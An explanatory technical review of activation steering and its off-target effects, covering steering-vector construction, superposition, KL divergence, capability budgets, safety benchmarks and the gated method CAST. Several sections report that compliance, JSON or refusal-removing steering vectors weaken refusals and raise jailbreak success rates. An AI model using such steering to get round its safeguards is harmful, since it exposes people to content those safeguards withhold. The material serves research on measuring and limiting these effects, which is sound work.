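# Techniques for reducing off-target effects of activation steering

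## What is activation steering, and why does it change things it was not meant to change?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its internal state while it generates text. An engineer adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at intermediate steps. The model then continues from the altered values. Its weights and the prompt stay the same. Researchers have used the method to make models more truthful, less sycophantic, more concise, and either more or less likely to refuse requests.

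Steering usually changes behaviours other than its target, and these changes are called off-target effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models towards some fifty behaviours each, one at a time, and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Steering towards each behaviour significantly changed roughly 22 to 33 others.

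### From hidden states to a steering vector

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them, so information accumulates from layer to layer. The vector at a given token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers. The model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

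Steering relies on the observation that many broad properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in the space of a model's hidden states. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) found one such direction by running a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracting the second set of hidden states from the first at one layer. When they added this difference to the hidden states while the model processed "I hate you because", it continued with a declaration of love instead of the insult it produced without steering.

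A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, since two words differ in more than one respect. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question; one ends with the answer letter that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter that shows its opposite. If h(x, y) is the hidden state at the answer letter for question x and answer y, the steering vector over N questions is

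v = (1/N) Σ [ h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ].

Whatever the two versions share cancels, and averaging weakens what is peculiar to single questions. This is the difference-of-means vector, and it remains the standard construction. To steer, one replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h + αv,

where the number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability of answers showing corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or modification. It was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at a strength of 1 and 0.45 at a strength of −1.

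The formula does not specify the layer, the token positions or the strength. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effect around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Turner and colleagues added their vector at a subset of token positions, while Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the prompt. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) used every position and layers 2 to 22. Practitioners still tune the strength by trial and error. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), too little does not change behaviour and too much degrades performance.

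### A fixed vector shifts every direction it overlaps

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that adding αv has the same effect as changing a layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds to its output for every input. Many of steering's off-target effects occur because αv is the same for every input.

Later layers extract information from a hidden state largely through dot products: multiply the matching entries of two vectors and add up the results. Suppose some later computation depends on w·h, the reading of the hidden state along a direction w. After steering, the reading becomes

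w·h′ = w·h + α(w·v).

The extra term does not depend on h, so the reading shifts by the same amount on every prompt, relevant or not. It is unchanged only if w and v are orthogonal (w·v = 0).

In a simplified example, each hidden state has just two numbers. The target direction is v = (1, 0), and an unrelated direction, w = (−0.28, 0.96), governs refusal. The model refuses whenever the hidden state's component along w is above zero. The overlap w·v is −0.28. Steering at a strength of 5 has the following effects on two harmful requests.

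| Request | Hidden state | Reading along v | Reading along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | (2, 5) | 2 → 7 | 4.24 → 2.84 |
| Harmful but disguised | (1, 1) | 1 → 6 | 0.68 → −0.72 |

Both readings along w fall by 1.4, which is 5 times 0.28. The model still refuses the plain request but now answers the disguised one. A constant shift in the hidden state can therefore leave most outputs unchanged and flip the ones near the threshold between refusing and answering. Real networks add more non-linear steps, and their results vary more than this toy case allows. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that, for some behaviours, the same vector moved the model away from the target behaviour on almost half of the inputs.

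Superposition is the standard explanation for why unrelated directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated, in very small networks, that a model can store more features than it has dimensions if the features interfere somewhat with one another. Interference here means a non-zero dot product between two feature directions, the definition that *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adopts. In one toy network, five features share a plane and form a pentagon. If their directions have length 1, neighbours have a dot product of 0.31 and the remaining pairs have one of −0.81, so no vector in the plane can move one feature and leave the other four unchanged. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, use superposition to explain why vectors built for harmless purposes disturb refusal.

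Large models have thousands of dimensions to spread their features over, so the overlaps are smaller, but they are still well above chance. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that a persona vector and the refusal direction had a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. For random directions, the similarity stayed within 0.05 of zero. These overlaps matter because the added vector often has to be at least as long as the hidden state, according to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026). If the two are equally long, an overlap of −0.28 lowers the hidden state's component along the refusal direction by 28% of the hidden state's length.

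*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same argument into a measure. If steering changes a hidden state from h to x, the unwanted change along a non-target direction f is f·(x − h). The measure is the square of this change, averaged over non-target directions. Features often lie in clusters, so a push towards one cluster can disturb many features together. Because nobody can list all the features of a large model, the measure in practice uses statistics of ordinary hidden states instead. Even so, on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, higher values went with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks tried, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

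The evidence is less settled on how well simple overlap predicts particular side effects. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) compared steering vectors with the refusal direction in six models. They measured how steering changed the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial harmful requests a model complies with. Cosine similarity to the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variance in that change in five of the models, but 2% in the smallest. Ong and colleagues looked at pairs drawn from all 67 behaviours, and the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects. They found no useful relation between similarity to the refusal direction and the measured effect on refusal.

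The two studies tested different things about the geometry. Li and colleagues studied one behaviour, and their headline figures come from the type of attack that showed the effect most clearly. Ong and colleagues mostly compared steering vectors with one another, but the direction that produces a behaviour may not be the one later layers use to detect it. Similarity is also symmetric, while side effects often are not. In the smallest model Ong and colleagues tested, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

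Their own forecasting method still uses a dot product but corrects both faults. It first estimates how the intervening layers transform the steering vector, then takes the dot product of the result with a probe, a small linear model trained on hidden states to detect the other behaviour. Among the side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction of change right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. The projection argument is therefore exact at the layer where the vector is added, but only approximate in later layers, and a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction is poor evidence that a vector is safe.

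### Strong steering produces unfamiliar hidden states

Some of the damage from steering does not depend on v overlapping with any particular feature. Stickland and colleagues note that a model is not trained on steered hidden states, so there is little reason to expect its later layers to handle them well. Xu and colleagues argue that ordinary hidden states concentrate in a thin region of the space, and that the later layers have learned to decode states in or near it. A steered state stays close to that region when the step along v is small but leaves it when the step is large.

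They tested the account by varying the steering strength on two models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. As strength increased, the preference for the target concept rose linearly at first and then flattened. The model's ability to produce a coherent answer to the task peaked near zero strength and declined in both directions. Past a certain strength, therefore, steering harder barely increases the preference for the target but keeps reducing coherence. They illustrate the extreme with a restaurant review that reads "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". They did not map the thin region directly; it is an assumption that fits these curves well. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found the same pattern when steering for lower toxicity, fear and sadness: the effect levelled off while repetition and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, worsened sharply.

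A control experiment by Ong and colleagues helps to separate the two causes. They steered each behaviour only at strengths where the text did not break down. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas random directions moved scores by about 0.007. At moderate strengths, the direction of the push seems to cause most of the harm, but its size matters more as the strength increases.

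### What steering damages

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) distinguish general losses in fluency and unrelated abilities from changes in behaviour closely related to the target. They also ask whether the related behaviour holds up under attack. Researchers measure these effects with benchmarks, judge models and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

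Loss of fluency is the easiest off-target effect to notice, but a steered model can also lose accuracy while still writing well-formed sentences. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, Nguyen and colleagues found that plain vector addition strong enough to succeed 30–40% of the time lowered task performance by 10–20%. Stickland and colleagues also saw benchmark losses in Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues, who limited their steering strengths after seeing text quality fall, found little change on a test of general knowledge. The size of the loss depends heavily on steering strength.

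Steering can make a model refuse too little or too much. *Steering Externalities* (2026) shows that vectors meant only to make a model compliant, or to make it format answers as JSON (a data format for software), weaken refusal and raise the success of jailbreaks. Li and colleagues found that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%, with no jailbreak in the prompt. Steering can also cause false refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) shows that adding the refusal direction makes models turn down harmless instructions. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), Lee, Padhi and colleagues give the example of a model steered this way that declined to name two countries that use the euro.

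### KL divergence

Many remedies need one number for how far steering has moved a model's predictions, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each step the model's output is a probability distribution over next tokens. For two such distributions p and q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[ p(x) / q(x) ],

where the sum runs over all tokens x. The result is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

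For example, in a vocabulary of two tokens, the unsteered model might give the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the steered model might give them 0.6 and 0.4. With the unsteered distribution first, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23 nats. With the steered distribution first, it is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or 0.31 nats.

The order of the distributions matters because each token's contribution is weighted by its probability under the first one. Putting the unsteered model first mainly penalises steering for making the model's usual tokens improbable, while putting the steered model first mainly penalises it for promoting tokens that the unsteered model would seldom produce.

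Methods differ in which model they put first in the divergence, and values from two papers are comparable only if the order matches. Stickland and colleagues put the steered model first, as does *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), which sums the divergence over all the tokens of an answer. *FishBack* (2026) puts the unsteered model first. Li and Kasneci use both orders and count only tokens typical of refusals. They put the unsteered model first on harmful prompts, where steering might remove refusals, and the steered model first on harmless prompts, where it might add new ones.

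Three kinds of technique try to keep such changes small. Gating uses a rule or a small classifier, called the gate, to detect which inputs need steering, and applies the steering vector only to those. Selective placement applies the vector only at chosen token positions, layers or neurons, so that it shifts fewer computations. Training with a KL penalty adjusts the model or the vector so that steering changes predictions on unrelated prompts only a little.

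## How are off-target effects measured, and what do the usual tests miss?

A damage score means little without the size of the target effect beside it, because a steering vector does almost no damage at very low strength. Goyal and Daumé III used five methods to stop an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from refusing harmless requests, then tested how well the steered model resisted jailbreaks. The least harmful method was a supervised steering vector, trained directly to make the desired answers more probable. It lowered safety by 19 points, while the others lowered it by 23 to 30. But it was also the least useful, raising compliance with harmless requests by only 4 points on one test set and lowering it by 21 on a harder one.

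*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), a study of a steering tool made by the company Goodfire, tested only one strong setting, so its results don't show whether a weaker setting would have preserved more accuracy and coherence.

### Pareto frontiers and capability budgets

One fair way to compare methods is to run each at many strengths and plot the target effect against the damage. The best points form a Pareto frontier, the settings where the target effect can't be increased without more damage. Suppose method A raises the target score by 10 points and lowers accuracy by 1 point, while method B raises the score by 30 and lowers accuracy by 4. These results alone don't show which method is better. If B at a lower strength raises the score by 18 points and lowers accuracy by 1, B is better at that level of damage. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) plots such curves, with the reduction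 in toxic text on one axis and the loss of general ability on the other.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, testing most of them at several strengths. They steered towards 500 concepts and had another model rate how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. They also combined losses in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other areas into one figure. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects. In the 9-billion-parameter model, for instance, one trained method raised the rating by 1.30 points with an average normalised loss of 0.12. The combined figure depends on the weight given to each part, so a user who cares mainly about one ability might rank the methods differently.

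The other fair comparison sets a limit on capability loss in advance. The limit might allow perplexity to rise by at most 5% and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to fall by at most 3%. Each method then runs at the strongest setting that stays within the limit, and the method with the largest target effect is judged best. The accuracy limit needs a clear unit, because a model that scores 60% could fall to 58.2% if the limit is 3% of its score, but to 57% if the limit is 3 percentage points.

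Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points to four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The budgets covered three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a described event). Raj first chose the layer with the largest effect on the behaviour and then tried four strengths in each direction. Let ΔA_k(α) be the change in accuracy on benchmark k at strength α, and let L_k(α) be the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. A strength fits a budget ε if

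min_k L_k(α) ≥ −ε.

Even a pessimistic estimate for the worst-hit benchmark has to stay within the budget. Among the strengths that met this requirement, Raj chose the one with the largest target effect and tested it unchanged on new questions. A setting passed if its target effect was still reliably positive and all three benchmarks still met the budget. At a budget of 1 point, 37.5% of the settings passed, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5. The target effects ranked almost the same on both sets of questions (rank correlation 0.945), which suggests that most settings failed because a benchmark went over budget.

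Sampling noise probably explains some of the failures at the 1-point limit. If steering turns 2% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, accuracy doesn't change, but the confidence interval for the change still reaches down to about −1 point. Testing against a small budget therefore requires a large test set. Staying within the budget also did not protect abilities that the three benchmarks don't measure.

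### What perplexity and MMLU leave out

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ),

where the sum runs over the tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each one. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Some researchers measure the steered model's perplexity on ordinary human text, such as the 20,000 Wikipedia sentences used in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*. This tests whether the model still predicts normal language, but it may miss new refusals or false statements because the model never has to answer a question. Others measure the perplexity of the text that the steered model writes. Predictable text scores well on this test, so a model that answers every question with "I cannot answer" can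 get an excellent score. For this reason, Goyal and Daumé III computed perplexity on answers to neutral requests, which a working model has no reason to refuse.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Because a model only has to choose an option, it can keep its score while its longer answers get worse. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's MMLU accuracy stayed flat up to a steering strength of 2, even though its perplexity had already risen by 30%. At a strength of 8, perplexity was almost five times its original value and MMLU accuracy had dropped to 31.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A 5% limit on the rise in perplexity would have ruled out the strength of 2, which a limit based on MMLU alone would have allowed.

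Both measures also give little information about conversations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) points out that nearly all steering tests use a single question and answer, and that one evaluation with 17 safety datasets did not measure whether the steered text was coherent. Yang and colleagues also found that when they switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the target effect often persisted, but answers tended to lose more fluency and relevance than in English.

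### Behaviour close to the target

Goyal and Daumé III define specificity as the extent to which steering changes only its target. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same. Control specificity means that behaviour close to the target stays the same. For example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also stays the same on unusual or hostile inputs, such as jailbreaks. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they list, most checked general specificity and none checked robust specificity.

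Their first use case was reducing false refusals, for example of a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five methods:

- the difference-of-means vector;
- the weights of a linear probe, used as a steering vector;
- the supervised steering vector;
- ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect and to produce the behaviour;
- partial orthogonalisation, which finds a direction for false refusals, removes part of its overlap with the direction for justified refusals, and deletes the result from the hidden states.

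In the main experiment, all five methods also used harmful requests to help preserve justified refusals. The researchers chose the steering strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. To test robustness, they combined each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 jailbreak prompts, for 2,500 attacks. Safety is 1 minus the harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for detecting harmful content. The table gives each unsteered score, followed by the range of changes across the five methods.

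| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | MMLU accuracy | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.55 (−0.08 to +0.03) | 0.97 (−0.10 to +0.01) | 0.55 (−0.30 to −0.19) |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.62 (−0.29 to −0.01) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) |
| Llama 3B | 0.68 (+0.16 to +0.32) | 0.49 (−0.08 to +0.02) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
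| Gemma 2B | 0.63 (+0.09 to +0.18) | 0.29 (−0.01 to 0.00) | 0.92 (+0.04) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

Most of these interventions would pass ordinary tests of general ability and safety. Only the supervised vector in Qwen caused significant losses in general ability, and safety on plain harmful requests mostly changed by a few points. But under jailbreaks, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. In the larger Llama model, it fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36. Including harmful examples in the training data did little to prevent this. In the same Llama model, the difference-of-means vector reduced safety by 28 points with or without them.

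Goyal and Daumé III projected hidden states onto two dimensions and found that jailbreak-prefixed harmful requests lay much nearer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. This would explain why a constant shift flips jailbreak-prefixed requests before plain ones, but the evidence is only suggestive because a two-dimensional projection discards most of the information in a hidden state.

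The numbers are better evidence that the problem exists than of which method suffers least, because each method was tested at only one strength and the methods reduced false refusals by different amounts. The largest gains often came with the largest losses under attack, as one would expect if several methods had similar trade-offs between the two but were tested at different points along them.

The second use case was steering models to follow a supplied passage even when it contradicts what they learned in training. One such passage names the wrong winner of the 1994 US college basketball championship. Steering raised accuracy on these questions by 8 to 27 points, and accuracy with no passage changed by between −7 and +5 points. When the models were given a distractor, such as a passage about the 1996 championship, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points across the four models, and in Qwen from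 25% to between 1% and 8%. No attacker was involved, so the weakness extends beyond jailbreaks.

The safety audit by Li and colleagues also found that jailbreaks reveal damage that mostly doesn't show up with plain requests. Steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points without a jailbreak, but steering toward some behaviours often raised it by more than 30 points when combined with simple jailbreak templates. The audit also measured false refusals, which are needed to interpret a fall in attack success. For example, a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights made the Qwen models harder to jailbreak, but it also made them refuse many more harmless requests.

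### Harmless vectors and the first few tokens

Goyal and Daumé III steered refusal itself, so some effect on safety was to be expected. *Steering Externalities* tests vectors built entirely from harmless data, on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The researchers built a compliance vector by pairing each of 100 harmless instructions with a refusing and a complying opening, and a JSON vector by comparing requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON.

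Both vectors had their intended effects. The compliance vector cut false refusals in Gemma from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON in Llama 2 from 61% to 74%. GPT-4 also rated the general quality of answers higher with the compliance vector in all three models, so a developer who ran just these tests would have seen only improvements.

The researchers then gave the models 400 harmful requests. With no jailbreak, the compliance vector raised the attack success rate in Llama 3 from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised it in Llama 2 from 0% to 11.5%. They also ran an automated attack that keeps revising a request in response to the model's answers. It succeeded on 77% of requests against the unsteered Llama 2, compared with 95% with the compliance vector and 88.75% with the JSON vector. Two other automated attacks also succeeded more often with steering, but each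 was tested on only 50 requests, so the smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, amounts to two requests.

The measured size of such effects also depends on which judge scores the responses. On a separate set of harmful requests, compliance steering lowered Llama 3's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one classifier, and from 86% to 30% according to a second judge, a fine-tuned language model. Comparisons of attack success or refusal rates across papers are therefore unreliable unless the papers used the same judge.

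To find where in an answer the damage occurs, the researchers collected 125 harmful requests and harmful answers to them from another model. They ran the original and steered models on each answer and computed the KL divergence between their predictions at every token. In Llama 3 and Gemma, with either vector, the divergence was largest at the first few tokens, then quickly levelled off. The peak was especially high on the harmful requests.

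Their explanation is that a safety-trained model largely settles whether to refuse in its opening words. If y is an answer to a request x and k is a small number of tokens, then

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens).

Steering mainly changes the first factor. Once an answer has begun with "Sure, here is" instead of "Sorry, I can't", the second factor makes a compliant continuation more likely. The measurement fits this account but does not prove it. Every answer in the test was already compliant, so from the second token onwards both models were predicting from the same compliant opening. That alone might explain why their later predictions matched, even if steering was still disturbing the hidden states.

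Perplexity is averaged over a whole text, so it can hide a large change at a single token. Suppose a refusal is 200 tokens long, and steering lowers the probability of its first token from 0.9 to 0.045 but leaves the other 199 unchanged. The model will now rarely begin that refusal, but the refusal's perplexity rises by only 1.5%, because the 20-fold drop adds ln 20, or about 3, to a sum of negative log-probabilities that is then divided by 200. A test that allows perplexity to rise by 5% would accept this change even if its text consisted of refusals, and Wikipedia sentences contain none.

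The same study shows that maps of hidden states can also be misleading. In a two-dimensional map of Llama 3's hidden states, compliance steering moved 60.8% of harmful requests to the harmless side of a dividing line, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. But compliance steering lowered refusals in that model by 14 points, as measured by the first classifier, while JSON steering lowered them by only 2.

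### Side effects across safety-related behaviours

Refusal is one safety-related behaviour among many. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark of 18 datasets to measure what they call entanglement, the effect of steering one such behaviour on the others. It covers nine areas:

- refusal of harmful requests;
- explicit bias, such as agreeing with toxic statements about a group;
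- implicit bias, such as relying on stereotypes to answer a question;
- hallucinations that contradict a supplied text;
- hallucinations with no basis in any source;
- social behaviour, including sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation;
- reasoning;
- honesty and factual accuracy;
- moral and political judgement.

They steered three models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on each of the first five areas and measured the effects on the rest. Two of their five methods, DIM and ACE, remove a direction from the hidden states or reset it to a typical value. The other three, CAA, PCA and LAT, add a vector. For refusal, they steered the models to stop refusing, as someone trying to misuse them would. They left out the reverse, which tends to make models refuse everything.

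If y_d is the unsteered score on dataset d and y′_d the steered one, a method's effectiveness is the average of (y′_d − y_d)/(1 − y_d) over the target datasets. This is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes on the n other datasets:

Entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)² ).

Squaring the changes gives large ones extra weight, but averaging can still hide them. If one dataset out of 16 moves by 40 points and the rest don't change, entanglement is only 10 points. The formula also counts improvements as entanglement, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that behaviour got worse.

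Entanglement in reasoning, the area most similar to MMLU, stayed below 2% whichever behaviour the researchers steered. Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed the most, by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. In the worst single cases, social behaviour deteriorated by 76% and commonsense moral judgement by 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. A developer who tested only reasoning would have missed nearly all of these effects, and one who tested a single model could not have predicted which way political answers would shift in another.

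Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement to get a single score for each method. On refusal, ACE scored between 5.96 and 9.68, the highest in every model. However, this ratio can again give weak interventions high scores. On bias, LAT scored above 7 in Gemma and Qwen, although no method achieved even 20% of the possible improvement there.

The benchmark also tests Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), a method from Lee, Padhi and colleagues that applies the vector only when a prompt's activations resemble a chosen pattern. Siu and colleagues compared three settings. The standard setting discards any combination of layer and strength whose KL divergence on harmless instructions exceeds 0.1. The second drops this filter and takes the most effective combination. The third also drops the filter but adds CAST.

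Without the filter, steering on refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. On refusal, the gate kept the extra effectiveness and brought entanglement back close to the standard level. On hallucination, gated steering was usually the most effective setting and added only a little entanglement. These averages still included failures. When Llama was steered against hallucinations that contradict a supplied text, the gated model complied with some harmful requests, showed much more explicit bias and did worse on moral questions. The gate did poorly overall on bias because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it, so it often applied the vector when it should not have.

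## Can steering be switched on only for the inputs that need it?

Most requests to a deployed model need no steering, but an always-on vector disturbs all of them. A gate can avoid this by classifying each prompt once, before the model starts to answer. If the gate stays closed, the model runs exactly as it would without steering, and there are no off-target effects. If it opens, the answer gets the full effect of the vector. For prompts that need no steering,

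average damage = false-alarm rate × damage when steered,

where the false-alarm rate is the share of these prompts on which the gate opens. The gate doesn't make the vector any less harmful. It only limits how many harmless prompts the vector reaches, and it also withholds steering from some prompts that needed it.

### How Conditional Activation Steering works

CAST, the method by Lee and colleagues, uses two kinds of vector. The behaviour vector is an ordinary steering vector, and in their main experiments it makes the model refuse. The condition vector is a direction in activation space that CAST uses to detect a class of prompts but never adds to a hidden state.

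Both vectors come from contrasting examples. For the behaviour vector, the researchers took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, and followed each with typical openings of refusals and compliant answers, which gave 10,000 pairs. They averaged the hidden states over the opening words. For the condition vector, they paired 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, with random Alpaca instructions and averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt, because the vector has to represent the request.

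At each layer, they subtracted the overall mean and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the examples vary most. If the examples differ mainly in whether they are harmful, this direction separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

To test a new prompt, CAST projects its hidden state h onto the condition vector c:

proj(h) = [ (c·h) / (c·c) ] c.

It then computes the cosine similarity between h and this projection and compares it with a threshold θ. The steered hidden state is

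h′ = h + f αv,

where f is 1 if the prompt passes the test and 0 otherwise. Since the projection is parallel to c, the cosine is simply the absolute value of the cosine similarity between h and c. For example, if h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the cosine is 0.6, so a gate that opens above 0.5 would open. It would also open for h = (−3, 4), because the test ignores the sign. In practice, the researchers first apply the tanh function, which compresses large values, to each entry of the projection.

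In some models, harmful prompts have a lower cosine with c than harmless prompts do, so the gate must open when the cosine is below the threshold. This can happen because the researchers centre the examples before extracting c but test the uncentred hidden state. The cosines for both groups may then lie on the same side of zero, with those for harmful prompts closer to it.

A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison. It computes the cosine for every training prompt at each candidate layer, tries the possible combinations and keeps the one with the highest F1 score:

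F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Precision, P, is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall, R, is the share of harmful prompts that the gate flags. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the search yielded layer 7 and a cosine below 0.048. For Zephyr, it yielded layer 2 and a cosine above 0.558, so each model needs its own search. The researchers chose the steering strength and the steered layers by hand.

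CAST checks the condition only once, while the model first processes the prompt. In Hermes 2 Pro, the check happens at layer 7, before the steered layers (15 and 17 to 24), so the gate needs no extra run of the model. If the gate opens, CAST adds the behaviour vector at every later token; otherwise it leaves the whole answer unsteered, whatever the model writes. *GAPS* (2026) describes CAST as a gate that acts at each generation step, but Lee and colleagues specify a single check in their implementation details.

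### Combining and reversing conditions

A rule can combine several condition vectors. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 1,300 Alpaca instructions to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice, then extracted a condition vector for each topic by contrasting it with all the others. An OR rule turns steering on if a prompt matches any of the chosen conditions. Each condition has its own layer and threshold. Llama 3.1 already refused many requests about crime and hate speech, and extra conditions made it refuse legal and health questions while still answering ordinary ones. Subtracting the behaviour vector instead removes refusals on a topic. Combining rules that add refusals with rules that remove them made the added refusals less reliable.

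OR rules also accumulate false alarms. If five conditions each open the gate on 2% of harmless prompts, the combined rule may open it on as many as 10%.

Reversing the comparison makes the gate steer exactly the prompts it otherwise leaves alone. A developer could use this to build an assistant that answers health questions and refuses everything else. If the original condition matches 90% of health questions and 5% of other prompts, the reversed gate steers 10% of health questions and 95% of other prompts towards refusal.

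If the condition is reversed so that the model refuses everything outside a permitted topic, the developer doesn't have to list every unwanted topic. Models restricted this way also refused prompts about gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware, none of which were in the training data for the condition vectors. The restriction worked best when the permitted topic differed clearly from the others. In tests, restricting a model to hate speech made it refuse other topics more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions.

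The researchers compared CAST with prompting only on this task, not on refusing harmful requests, the main use they tested. Their prompt was a simple instruction to answer requests in the permitted category and refuse all others. For most categories, CAST increased refusals of other topics by more than this instruction did on average. A more carefully written prompt might do better.

### How well CAST separated harmful from harmless prompts

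For the main test, Lee and colleagues used 500 new Alpaca instructions and 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with CAST.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: always on | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: always on | Harmless: CAST |
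|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 (32B) | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| OLMo | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |

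The always-on vector made most of the models nearly useless, while CAST kept most of the increase in refusals of harmful requests and added few refusals of harmless ones. On the same prompts, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained to be safe, refused 88.4% of harmful requests and 3.0% of harmless ones. CAST brought several models close to these rates without changing their weights.

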